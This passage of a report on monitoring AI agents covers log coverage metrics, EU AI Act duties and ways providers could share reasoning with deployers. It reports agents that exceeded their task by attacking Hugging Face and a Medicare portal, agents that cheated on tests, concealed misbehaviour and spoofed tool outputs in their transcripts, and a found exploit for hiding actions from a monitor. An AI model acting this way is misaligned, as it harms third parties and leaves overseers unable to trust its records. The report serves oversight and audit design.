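These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus entered into force on 27 July and postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, such as credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

None of the three articles mentions a model's reasoning. Article 12 lists specific log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must include the times of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result.

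The Act is better read as requiring a record of events but not the raw reasoning. A regulator could argue that reasoning is itself an event "relevant" to identifying a risk, if the risk shows nowhere else. That argument has some force against a company that runs its own model and can read the text, but it is weak against a deployer that rents one, because Articles 19 and 26 cover only logs under the deployer's control, and it can't keep text it never received. A trace like the refund agent's, with content switched on, would go a long way towards meeting Article 12. A tree of spans without content, which the default settings produce, probably would not, since it would show that the instalment agent made a decision but not what it decided or about whom.

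### Work at ISO and NIST

The Act doesn't specify which fields a log must have. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard on AI system logging, should fill that gap. It describes which logging functions an AI system should have and how to structure the information. In 2025 it reached the draft stage at which national standards bodies vote. A deployer should check whether ISO has published the final text before citing it in a contract. OpenTelemetry's conventions could supply the attribute names, and ISO's standard could supply the list of what to log.

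In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative, and its cybersecurity centre published a concept paper on the identity and authorisation of software agents. The paper's questions include how agents can log their actions in a tamper-proof way and how to link each action to the person who authorised it. The paper only collects questions and proposes a demonstration project, so deployers have nothing to comply with yet. A deployer could still answer both questions for the refund agent by keeping chained records that include the customer's account and the approving manager.

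## Testing whether the record is complete

If a tool call never reaches the log, the trace is shorter, but a reader can't tell that anything is missing. The shop therefore needs to measure how much of the refund agent's run reaches its monitor, and to run tests that would expose missing records.

### Coverage of the refund agent

Coverage is the share of the events a monitor requires that reach it in usable form:

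coverage = required events received in usable form ÷ required events that occurred

A record is usable if it contains the values needed to apply the monitoring rules. A payment span recorded under OpenTelemetry's default settings omits the amount, so it counts as missing.

Suppose the shop runs its own harness with content recording switched on. It uses OpenAI's closed API with reasoning summaries switched on, and leaves web search and compaction to OpenAI. The thirteen events then divide as follows:

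| Record | Events | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Order lookup, task sent to the courier's agent, its reply, payment, email, memory write | 6 |
| Partial | Reasoning in the four model calls (summaries only), web search | 5 |
| Missing | Content of the compacted context, parcel lookup by the courier's agent | 2 |

Coverage is 6/13, or 46%, if only full records count, and 11/13, or 85%, if partial ones count too. Reporting both figures is better than giving each partial record half a point and reporting 65%, which would be false precision because a summary either contains the sentence a rule needs or doesn't. If the shop moves the web search to its own tool gateway, the lower figure rises to 54%.

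Both figures also assume that every summary arrives. If nine in ten were missing, the shop would receive 0.4 summaries per refund on average instead of four, and the higher figure would fall from 85% to 57%. Coverage therefore needs to be measured over many runs rather than assumed from a design document.

### Weighting coverage by rule

The 46% treats a missing payment record and a missing summary of the agent's closing thoughts as equally serious. It also gives credit for half of what a rule needs, although a rule that compares two events can't run on one. A better figure starts from the rules. Give each rule r a weight w for the harm it prevents, and let c be 1 if every event the rule needs arrives in usable form, and 0 otherwise:

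weighted coverage = Σ wᵣcᵣ ÷ Σ wᵣ

With five rules and invented weights, the calculation for the refund agent looks like this:

| Rule | Events needed | Can the monitor check it? | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay only after the courier's reply confirms the return | 7, 10 | Yes | 5 |
| Refund only to the original payment method | 2, 10 | Yes | 5 |
| Email only the address on the order | 2, 11 | Yes | 3 |
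| No personal data in web searches | 4 | No, some queries may be missing | 2 |
| Compaction must not alter a fact a payment depends on | 7, 8 | No | 1 |

The monitor can check rules worth 13 of the 16 points, or 81%. Suppose the shop stops trusting the courier's reply and wants the courier's own tracking record before it pays. The first rule then needs event 6, which the shop can't see, and weighted coverage drops to 8 of the 16 points, or 50%. The plain count stays at 46%, so the shop couldn't tell from it that the monitor can no longer check the most important rule.

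Small losses matter more for rules that need many events. If each record arrives 95% of the time and losses are independent, the monitor receives both events for a two-event rule in 90% of runs. For a rule that needs twenty file reads, it receives all twenty in only 36%. Real losses tend to cluster, because an outage may delete every record from one run and none from the next, so the true share of complete sets is probably higher. Still, a loss rate that would be acceptable for a performance dashboard can make a rule about what an agent has read unreliable.

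### Seeding known events

To test whether the record is complete, the shop has to get the number of events from a source other than the monitor's log, because the log contains only the records the shop received.

The shop can test the record most directly by creating the events itself. It sets up a test customer, a test payment account and an order for a coffee machine at 481.37 euros, an amount that is easy to find in a log. It then runs the refund and looks for each of the thirteen events. To test the web search, it can put an invented model name in the complaint and look for that name in the recorded queries. For the parcel lookup, it would have to ask the courier to set up a dummy parcel and report what its agent did.

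The shop should also seed events where instruments are likely to fail without raising an error, such as a model call that bypasses the framework, a note the harness saves on its own, and a run that crashes halfway through a payment. At least one seeded refund should break a rule, so the test covers the alarm as well as the log.

OpenAI tested a new monitoring system for models that work for long periods by replaying a small set of internal environments in which the model had previously taken misaligned actions. The new safeguards caught considerably more of these actions, and OpenAI judged all the misses to be of low severity. A replay like this tests both whether the monitor receives events and whether it classifies them correctly, so after a miss the deployer still has to find out which of the two failed.

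A clean result from a few test runs doesn't prove much. If 100 seeded payments all arrive, the true loss rate could still be as high as about 3%, at 95% confidence. About 300 would all have to arrive to lower that limit to 1%. Seeding also doesn't test for the loss of events that nobody thought to seed.

### Comparing the trace with outside records

To find gaps in the trace that nobody anticipated, the shop can compare it with records that separate systems keep for other purposes. The payment company lists every refund it paid, the mail server lists every email, and the operating system can log every connection from the harness's machine. The shop should match the records in both directions. A refund without a span means that the trace lost a record or that the agent has another way to issue refunds, and a span with no matching refund may mean that the payment failed after the harness recorded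 it.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) contains a worked example. METR was investigating how OpenAI's agents came to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents had used a server inside OpenAI as an improvised message board, and their messages were still on it. To check whether it was missing any transcripts of the agents' runs, METR drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts it had for the action that posted each one.

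OpenAI assembled the first set of about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of known intrusion steps, and the set did badly on the test. Of the 100 sampled messages, 15 concerned the attack, and METR could trace only three to the agents that wrote them. OpenAI traced six with a more careful search, then repeated the test on a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then supplied nearly 1,200 transcripts, selected by searching for the board's location on the server. In the combined set, METR found the exact action for 93 of 100 messages, only the agent for six, and neither for one.

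An auditor of the refund agent should test in the same direction, drawing refunds at random from the payment company's list and looking for them in the trace. If the shop chooses which runs are relevant, the auditor will see only what the shop already knew to look for. But this method can't detect an action that left no mark in either record. METR's sample came from one message board, and some of the agents had also communicated elsewhere.

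### Reconciling tokens with text

Billed tokens are another outside count. At the end of the month, the shop can add up the output tokens in its trace and compare the total with the provider's bill. If the trace lists 41 million and the bill lists 43 million, almost 5% of the model's output came from calls missing from the trace. The refund agent needs its own API key, because otherwise the difference will include tokens from the shop's other projects.

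The same check works within a single call, where a monitor can use the reasoning token count to detect a missing summary, but not a poor one. A user of OpenAI's o3 model posted an example in the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*. The response used 560 output tokens, 512 of them for reasoning, and ended in a tool request. The user had asked for a detailed summary, but the summary field held an empty list, and the response included no encrypted copy of the reasoning.

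### Alerts for fields that fall empty

Fields can also stop filling up after the deployer has tested them. The evidence for this comes mostly from individual users' reports.

The user who posted the o3 example estimated that more than 90% of his calls returned no summary, while another user in the thread received summaries about a quarter of the time. OpenAI replied that it had rolled back the change responsible, but at least two users said the problem remained, and one of them reported it with GPT-5 too. In *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*, McCanna, a Claude Code user, describes opening his saved session logs to read the model's reasoning and finding a 600-character signature with no text. He advises readers to know this before promising anyone an audit trail.

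The remedy is to track how often each field is filled and raise an alarm when the share drops. Suppose summaries normally accompany 80% of the refund agent's calls that use more than 500 reasoning tokens. If calls are independent, five such calls in a row would all lack summaries by chance about once in 3,000 times, so an alarm at that point is reasonable. The shop should compute the share separately for each model and type of call. *Missing Gemini thought summaries* reports a loss that did not affect streaming calls, so an average over all calls could have hidden it.

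In the o3 thread, a developer whose app displayed the agent's reasoning had a second model write a "fake" version whenever the summary was empty. That may be harmless on a loading screen, but if the same text were logged, the field would never look empty. The alarm would never go off, and a monitor would be reading reasoning that the agent never produced.

### The attack on Hugging Face

Two incidents in 2026 show how much a complete record is worth when nobody reads it. In the first, OpenAI agents taking an internal test of hacking skills attacked Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July. According to METR, about 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI's technical report on the incident, published in August, describes what the company had in front of it and when:

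| Date (2026) | Evidence | Response |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | The information did not reach the leaders of incident response |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about network scanning | Staff traced it to the test and the message board, and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the server that hosted the board | OpenAI opened a security incident, rebuilt the server and resumed the tests on 7 July |
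| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack | OpenAI asked the next day, as a customer, whether its own data was affected |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | OpenAI began stopping the tests |
| 20 July | Credentials in OpenAI's files matched those taken from Hugging Face | OpenAI told Hugging Face that its agents were probably involved |

OpenAI thus made the connection nine days after the attack began, 23 days after the first alert in the table and about eight weeks after its staff first saw the message board. iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* cites people familiar with the investigation who say OpenAI noticed only well after the threat had been contained and the FBI alerted.

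The final step depended on records at both companies. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, Willison (2026) writes that OpenAI asked Hugging Face to revoke some exposed credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already revoked them. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's server and an outside account that the agents used for storage. Each company could have investigated for longer without knowing that the other was looking at the same event.

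An opaque API can't explain the delay, because OpenAI ran the model, the harness and the servers, and had the raw reasoning. A monitor reading the transcripts would have had plenty of evidence, since the agents often wrote openly about cheating on the test, and METR found that they recognised the attack as outside their task. OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that the reasoning monitor it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. METR's investigation didn't cover that estimate.

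No such monitor covered these runs, because OpenAI's reasoning monitoring had concentrated on staff use of coding agents rather than on research. The newsletter AiNews had reported that OpenAI's monitor for internal coding agents covered more than 99.9% of agent activity. That figure may well be correct, but it apparently excluded the kind of run that the Hugging Face attack came from. To interpret a coverage figure like this, a reader needs to know which activity it is based on.

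People did read the alerts of 27 June and 5 July, so the failure there was different. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these and other signals as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. The company accepts that some early signals could have prompted it to respond sooner.

Some records were missing, which hampered the investigation more than the discovery. Most of METR's transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. Some broke off early, and in others a reset of the agent's container, the isolated environment in which it ran, had erased recent steps. METR estimates that resets erased 3–4% of the record of the agents' activity after they found the board. The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, so METR looked for moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by running a date command, and estimated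 the times in between. OpenAI retrieved the exact times of 20 tool calls so that METR could check the method. A deployer can avoid having to estimate times by recording one with every event.

Agents had altered how a tool call appeared in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the set. One transcript contained a command to print "REAL" but showed the output as "SPOOFTEST". METR found only small, obvious tests of the technique, and the steps to set it up remained visible. OpenAI's report says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs available to its graders and monitors. That is hard to reconcile with METR's account unless OpenAI means different logs or a narrower kind of tampering. METR's account is more convincing because it gives examples from the transcripts. It also supports keeping a second record outside the agent's reach, since a log on the tool's side would have shown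 which command actually ran.

Companies don't read every transcript, partly because doing so is expensive. Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens. METR used about $400,000 worth of free API credits over six days and still had to leave most of the reading to AI agents, whose judgement it describes as unreliable.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

On 19 June, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent researching medical spending gained access to non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had read patient records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses government emails and messages released in November to reconstruct what happened next.

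OpenAI had documented the access internally by 12 August, 54 days later. (TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* (2026) dates the discovery to 11 August.) The company found it during a review of billions of past runs, which, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*, it had started after the Hugging Face attack. So OpenAI already had an adequate record of the run, but without that attack the record might have stayed unread much longer.

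Another 29 days passed before OpenAI notified Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. OpenAI had already read the record, so this delay was in reporting. On 10 September, OpenAI sent the notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public, and staff first saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The agency had also failed to notice the access on its own system. After the notice arrived, its security team went through its logs to check that the agent had done no more than OpenAI described. That suggests it had some records, but not that they were complete. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese wants the investigation to establish why government systems did not detect the breach. Until it does, it is unclear whether the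 access went unrecorded or was recorded but nobody read the record.

The 54 days are relevant to how long a deployer should keep its logs. If OpenAI had deleted its transcripts after 30 days, its August review would have found nothing. Keeping them for six months, as suggested for the refund agent's full content, would have been enough.

Both incidents also suggest measuring how long after an event a person responds. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI set a goal of notifying staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging a problem. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes. OpenAI is also adding automated probes that regularly test whether its controls work. The shop can do the same on a small scale by seeding an improper refund on a Friday evening and timing the response.

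## Obtaining the access that only the provider can give

The shop can use seeded refunds and token counts to detect that a record is missing, but not to recover it. If the shop has moved its web search to its own gateway, three gaps remain on the provider's side: the reasoning in the four model calls, the content of the compacted context if OpenAI does the compacting, and proof of which model decided to pay. The largest gap is the reasoning. The provider could hand it over, answer questions about it, keep it sealed until something goes wrong, or let somebody else inspect it.

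### Raw reasoning under contract

The simplest arrangement is for the provider to return the full reasoning to customers who promise to use it only for monitoring. Providers already give evaluators the full reasoning. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI gave it API access to the model with the raw chain of thought. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought.

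METR signed a non-disclosure agreement for the GPT-5.6 Sol test. A deployer's contract would need stricter terms, because the deployer would receive reasoning from every run. The contract might forbid training on the reasoning, limit how long the deployer keeps it and name the staff who may read it. The provider would have to trust the deployer's honesty and security, since a thief could take the reasoning from the deployer's logs.

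The deployer already pays for the reasoning tokens, so its main extra cost would be running a monitor to read them. A large customer might privately negotiate an exception to the providers' standard terms, but a shop that automates refunds has little to bargain with. If the shop needs the raw reasoning text, an open-weight model is the more realistic choice.

### A verdict from the provider's monitor

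The provider could instead run a monitor next to the model and return only the monitor's verdict. The shop would register a question in advance, such as "Is the agent about to pay without believing that the parcel is back?" When the model requested the payment, the monitor would read the raw reasoning and return a score, such as 93 out of 100, and the shop's gateway would hold the payment.

A whole-number score from 0 to 100 carries at most log₂ 101 (about 6.7) bits of information about the reasoning, regardless of its length, so it is nearly useless for training a rival model. But a customer who could ask a thousand yes-or-no questions about the same reasoning could extract up to a thousand bits and reconstruct parts of the text. The provider would have to fix the questions beforehand and allow only a few per response.

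The shop would have to trust that the provider's monitor works and that the provider will report alarms that make its model look bad. A review of OpenAI's internal monitoring shows why the shop should test such a service with seeded runs. METR and Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, each sent a researcher to OpenAI between 21 July and 11 August. According to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*, the researchers found an exploit that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from the monitor. They also found a potential way for Codex agents to bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. OpenAI says it has patched every vulnerability that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators haven't verified the fixes.

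Each verdict requires an extra model call and delays the action. The shop could reduce the calls and the delay by requesting a verdict only before a payment, so each refund would need one verdict instead of four.

Providers already sell or run similar checks. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern AI models in use, describes AWS's configurable guardrails, OpenAI's free moderation service and Google's adjustable thresholds for four categories of harm. Anthropic enforces its usage policy on its own servers and reports refusals to the caller. But these services look for prohibited content, and a deployer can't use them to ask why its agent is making a payment. Anthropic's hosted agents come closer, since a server there can deny a tool call and return a code such as `high_risk`. OpenAI already monitors the reasoning of its own agents, so a version for customers seems technically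 feasible.

### Probe scores with each response

A provider could also run a probe on the model's activations and return the probe's score. It would first need labelled examples, such as runs in which an agent paid too early and runs in which it didn't, and collecting these would take the most work. It would also need to refit the probe for each new model, because a probe's weights fit only the activations of the model it was trained on.

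Probes have not yet been proven to detect an agent's motives, and the deployer would have no text to check the score against. The deployer would therefore depend on the provider's published error rates and its own seeded runs.

Sharing a score is safer than sharing the activations, some of which could help a rival reconstruct the model, but scores can also help an attacker. A fraudster who could see the score for each complaint could keep rewording the complaint until the score fell. The provider should therefore return a coarse result, such as low, medium or high, and the deployer should never show it to customers. In documentation from May 2026, Ansari found no vendor that offered activation monitoring through its API.

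### Sealed reasoning that an auditor can open

Many deployers already store a copy of the model's reasoning in the encrypted blocks that they send back to the provider on later calls. They need an agreement on when the provider will decrypt these blocks.

Suppose the refund agent issues a refund for a coffee machine that never arrived. The shop sends the encrypted reasoning block from its log to the provider. The provider decrypts it on its own premises in front of an auditor both companies accept. The auditor reads the reasoning and reports only whether the agent knew the parcel was missing.

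A dishonest provider could show the auditor a different text. To rule this out, it could return a commitment with every response:

c = H(reasoning ‖ random value)

H is a hash function, as in the chained log, and the provider puts the random value inside the encrypted block. When the provider decrypts the block, the auditor recomputes the digest and compares it with c in the shop's log. A match shows that the provider fixed this text at the time of the response, but not that the text reflects what caused the payment.

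The commitment adds only a few bytes to each response, but every opening takes an expert's time, and the provider has to keep its old decryption keys. The deployer should keep its own copy of the blocks, because the provider may have deleted its records by the time anyone asks. According to Ansari, OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days by default, and Google's standard period is 90 days, or 60 for some models.

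A deployer can't use sealed reasoning to stop a payment, so the reasoning is better suited to investigations and disputes. A provider would probably agree to open the sealed blocks only under an individual contract, and the deployer would have to ask for that term.

### Hardware attestation of which model ran

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a computer in which the hardware can certify what software is running. The chip computes a digest of the software and model weights it has loaded, then signs the digest with a private key that never leaves the chip. To tie the certificate to one decision, the signed statement must also cover the request and the response:

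certificate = Sign(H(weights) ‖ H(software) ‖ H(request) ‖ H(response))

Without seeing the weights, the shop checks the signature against the chip maker's public key and compares the first digest with the one published for the approved model. If METR recorded the same digest when it tested the model, the shop would also know that METR's findings are about the model that approved its 480-euro payment.

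The shop would have to trust the chip maker and whoever published the digest. The certificate would identify the model, but it wouldn't show that the model had behaved well.

Ansari reports that Google sells secure virtual machines and that NVIDIA documents the feature for its H100 and B200 chips. But in May 2026, none of the surveyed vendors offered it through its model API. Ansari expects basic attestation to take two to three years and certificates for individual outputs to take five to ten. Zero-knowledge proofs, which use mathematics instead of trusted hardware to prove that a given model produced an output, still add far too much computation for large models.

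Ansari counts the `signature` fields in Anthropic's and Google's responses as a form of signing already in use, but notes that they don't give third parties verifiable proof of origin. The shop therefore couldn't use one to prove to a court which model had paid.

### Evaluators working inside the provider

Evaluators inside the provider can examine matters that none of these records would settle, such as whether the provider's monitor works and whether training has made the reasoning less informative. They study the company's systems, not individual refunds. In 2026, providers gave outside evaluators the following access:

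| Period | Evaluators | What they could examine | Limits on publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to March | METR, at four companies | Internal models with raw reasoning; non-public information on how each company used and monitored AI | Companies could redact their information or withdraw silently, but couldn't veto the joint report |
| June | METR, on GPT-5.6 Sol | Raw reasoning through an API; OpenAI's answers to questions about risk | OpenAI could legally block conclusions that depended on non-public information |
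| 21 July to 11 August | METR and Redwood, at OpenAI | Internal code, documentation and some technical staff | Only a broad summary is public; the evaluators couldn't independently disclose redactions |
| From 16 November | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | Selected unreleased models, training data, monitoring records and staff, depending on the evaluator | Terms differ; Apollo may explain how redactions affect its conclusions |

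METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol shows why evaluators want deeper access. The model cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI had caught and reported this. If a later model misbehaves less, it may have improved or it may have learned to evade the monitors. METR says a traditional pre-release evaluation can't distinguish these cases, because that requires deep access to internal systems.

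The November agreements address part of this problem. The newsletter writer thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. They will test the claim, among others, that the reasoning behind any attempt at subversion would be detectable. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with access to training checkpoints and monitoring records. A second METR assessment, of the monitor itself, still depends on agreement about scope.

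In September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators the same access as an employee. thezvi welcomes the new agreements but says they fall well short of that because evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal chat and can speak only to certain people. None of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams. These are serious limits on an audit, though Apollo and METR still get far more access than any customer.

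Anthropic has also promised access comparable to an employee's, starting with Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic lets evaluators it has worked with before decide what to publish but reserves the right to approve reports by new ones.

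A deployer can't buy this kind of access. It can read the published findings and check which parts of the provider's monitoring they covered.

### Whether black-box access is enough for an audit

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argued for deeper access before these arrangements existed, and it distinguishes several levels. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs and read outputs. Grey-box access adds limited internal information, such as some activations. White-box access covers the weights, all activations and the ability to train the model further. Outside-the-box access covers code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests.

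An auditor with black-box access has to guess which inputs might make the model fail, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. White-box access lets the auditor calculate which changes to an input would push the model towards a failure. Black-box tests also can't separate the model from the filters around it, so a good result may be due to a filter that the next product won't have. A developer that knows the tests can correct the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying flaw.

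Casper and colleagues also argue that internal access can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that panders to users' politics, but the same reasoning applies to refunds. An auditor with black-box access can test whether a customer's anger affects refunds by comparing the results of many angry and polite complaints. White-box access also lets the auditor test whether a classifier can tell the two groups apart from the model's activations. If no classifier can, anger is unlikely to influence the decision. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that these methods are imperfect.

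*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box testing as the minimum for an informative audit because it works on any model, carries less risk than deeper access and examines what the system does. This is compatible with Casper and colleagues' position, since a minimum may still be insufficient. But the paper goes too far in saying that the results are guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. A provider may serve a different version later, and a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. METR saw GPT-5.6 Sol reason about its evaluation environment.

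Another objection is that deeper access could leak a company's secrets. Casper and colleagues propose letting auditors run analyses through a special API without copying the weights, or having them work on site under contracts like those in financial auditing. They concede that designing such an API is an unsolved problem. In the METR and Redwood pilot, both researchers worked on site with an escort and used OpenAI's devices, which never left the building.

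Casper and colleagues argue convincingly that auditors should have deep access, but that doesn't mean every deployer needs the weights. The shop couldn't learn from the weights why its agent paid a particular customer. It would need evidence from the run itself.

### Ansari's feasibility ratings

Ansari covers twenty mechanisms: six for monitoring, seven for verification and seven for enforcement. Each is rated on a scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative", based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and AWS. Fifteen are rated "currently deployable", which means that a major provider already has the underlying technology in commercial use, though the mechanism itself may be incomplete or unable to withstand an attack.

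Access to reasoning gets the top rating because providers expose some trace of it, even if only a summary. Ansari makes clear that the rating doesn't cover whether the trace is truthful. The survey also assesses each mechanism against twelve kinds of adversary, one for each combination of four roles and three levels of capability. Access to reasoning is adequate against only two of them, users of low and medium capability.

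Anthropic stopped returning raw reasoning to callers starting with the Claude 4 models, so the survey overstates this access when it says that callers can get raw reasoning by requesting it.

Ansari rates seventeen of the twenty mechanisms inadequate against a state-level deployer, defined in the survey as a government with the resources to run models on its own hardware. The other three (hardware attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits) offer only partial protection. These ratings matter more for a treaty between governments than for a shop, but they also show how much the other seventeen mechanisms depend on the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

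Ansari assigned all the ratings alone, and a second rater then checked seven of them, chosen at random. They agreed on five, and the second rater was one step more cautious on the other two, one of which was access to reasoning. Cohen's kappa adjusts such agreement for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The observed agreement is 5/7, or 0.71, and kappa is 0.53, which implies a chance agreement of about 0.39. Weighted kappa, which penalises small disagreements less, is 0.74. Ansari warns against relying on either figure, and one more disagreement would have cut the observed agreement to 0.57. The ratings are useful as one informed person's reading of the documentation.

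### Answering the providers' objections

Providers worry that rivals could use a model's raw reasoning to imitate it. Sharing a verdict from the provider's own monitor addresses this concern best, because the deployer receives a few bits of information instead of the text. The provider still has to limit how many questions the deployer can ask.

Privacy is another problem, because a monitor that stored reasoning for later review would break the provider's zero-retention agreements. The provider could compute a verdict in memory and then discard the reasoning, but it would have nothing left to investigate. Sealed reasoning is a better solution because the deployer holds the only lasting copy and decides whether to ask for it to be opened, while the provider keeps only the keys. The auditor may still read a customer's private details, so the contract should limit each opening to the disputed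 run.

The hardest objection to showing customers the reasoning is that it would put pressure on the provider to train the reasoning to look acceptable. Returning verdicts instead doesn't remove this pressure, because customers would complain about alarms and the provider could train the model until the alarms stopped.

A provider's promise not to grade models' reasoning during training may not be enough. OpenAI has disclosed that it accidentally did this with several models, including GPT-5.4 Instant, despite its policy against it. It found no clear loss of monitorability but expects that enough pressure of this kind would cause one. Evaluators inside the company are the best safeguard, since they can examine the training records. Apollo's access at OpenAI includes records of training interventions, and Apollo will test, among other claims, whether training didn't encourage subversion.

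### What suppliers owe under the EU AI Act

European law gives some deployers a basis for requesting access. Under Article 25(4) of the AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system and a company that supplies an AI model for it must have a written agreement (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 25*, text as amended in July 2026). It must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the system's provider needs to comply with the Act. For the instalment agent, the shop would be the system's provider, and OpenAI or Anthropic would be the supplier.

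CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026) had already interpreted the earlier wording as covering models, and the amended text now mentions them explicitly. CERRE describes an exemption for suppliers that use a free and open-source licence, but the article excludes general-purpose models from it, so releasing one openly doesn't remove the duty.

The shop would have a good argument for complete search queries, notices of compaction and the exact model version, because it can't keep an adequate log without them. Its argument for raw reasoning would be weaker, since the Act's logging rules don't mention reasoning. Under the article, the assistance a supplier must give also depends on the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a supplier could reply that no major provider offers raw reasoning as standard. The EU's AI Office may publish voluntary model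 terms for such contracts, which would help small companies that can't negotiate their own.

Under Article 25(2), when a company turns a general AI system into a high-risk one by changing its purpose, the original provider must supply documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted technical access for testing. These duties don't apply if the provider has clearly specified that its system must not become a high-risk one, so a deployer should read the terms of service first.

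Article 53 applies to general-purpose models even when the finished system isn't high-risk. It requires the provider to document the model's capabilities and limitations for companies that build on it. A company can cite this when asking how monitorable a model is, but not when asking for the reasoning behind one payment.

Article 25 almost certainly doesn't help the shop with its refund agent. Even for the instalment agent, the shop probably can't rely on the article before December 2027.

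### A draft minimum standard (author's synthesis)

The following draft is the author's own synthesis, and no provider or regulator has endorsed it. It doesn't require providers to give deployers raw reasoning. Every API response would contain these fields, where they apply:

| Field | What it is for |
|---|---|
| Exact version of the model that answered, including after a fallback | Checking that an approved model made the decision |
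| Reasoning token count, with a status such as none, summarised, omitted, redacted or dropped | Distinguishing missing text from a call without reasoning |
| Label on any readable reasoning: raw text, summary or progress update | Preventing a monitor from mistaking one for another |
| Encrypted reasoning and a commitment to its text | Letting an auditor verify the reasoning later |
| Every tool call on the provider's servers, with full arguments, times and page addresses | Checking what data the agent sent out and what it read |
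| Every compaction or context edit, with the replacement text | Establishing what the model still had in its context |
| Verdict on each question the deployer registered, with the monitor's version | Acting on reasoning that the deployer can't read |

Several of these fields are already available from at least one provider. For example, Anthropic returns readable compaction summaries, and OpenAI reports why it has removed earlier reasoning. The commitment and the verdict would require new work. Attestation isn't on the list because it isn't ready, but providers should add it when it is.

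Providers would also give 30 days' machine-readable notice before changing anything a monitor depends on, including default settings, the model behind an alias, the summariser, the provider's monitor, retention periods and decryption keys. With this notice, a deployer moving from Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.7 would have known that its summaries were about to stop. For urgent security fixes, providers could send the notice on the same day.

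For each new model, the provider would compare the model's monitorability with its predecessor's and report any training that graded the model's reasoning. OpenAI has set a useful precedent by adding monitorability results to the system cards of several older models and releasing much of its test suite.

Access would depend on a person's role:

| Role | Routine access | Additional access after an incident |
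|---|---|---|
| Deployer's monitoring team | All the fields above | The auditor's findings on the disputed run |
| Provider's monitoring team | Raw reasoning and activations, within the customer's retention terms | Any blocks the deployer submits for opening |
| Independent auditor | The provider's monitor, its error rates and the relevant training records, on site | Raw reasoning from the disputed run |
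| Regulator | The auditor's full report, with a list of redactions | The auditor's evidence, where the law allows |

The auditor would be free to publish its conclusions and to disclose that something was redacted, even if the redacted material stays secret. The provider could pay for the audit, but it shouldn't choose the auditor on its own.

The shop can't impose this standard on providers, but it can send each one the list of fields before choosing a model. If a provider refuses to supply a field that one of the shop's rules needs, the shop will at least know about the gap in its monitoring before it commits.
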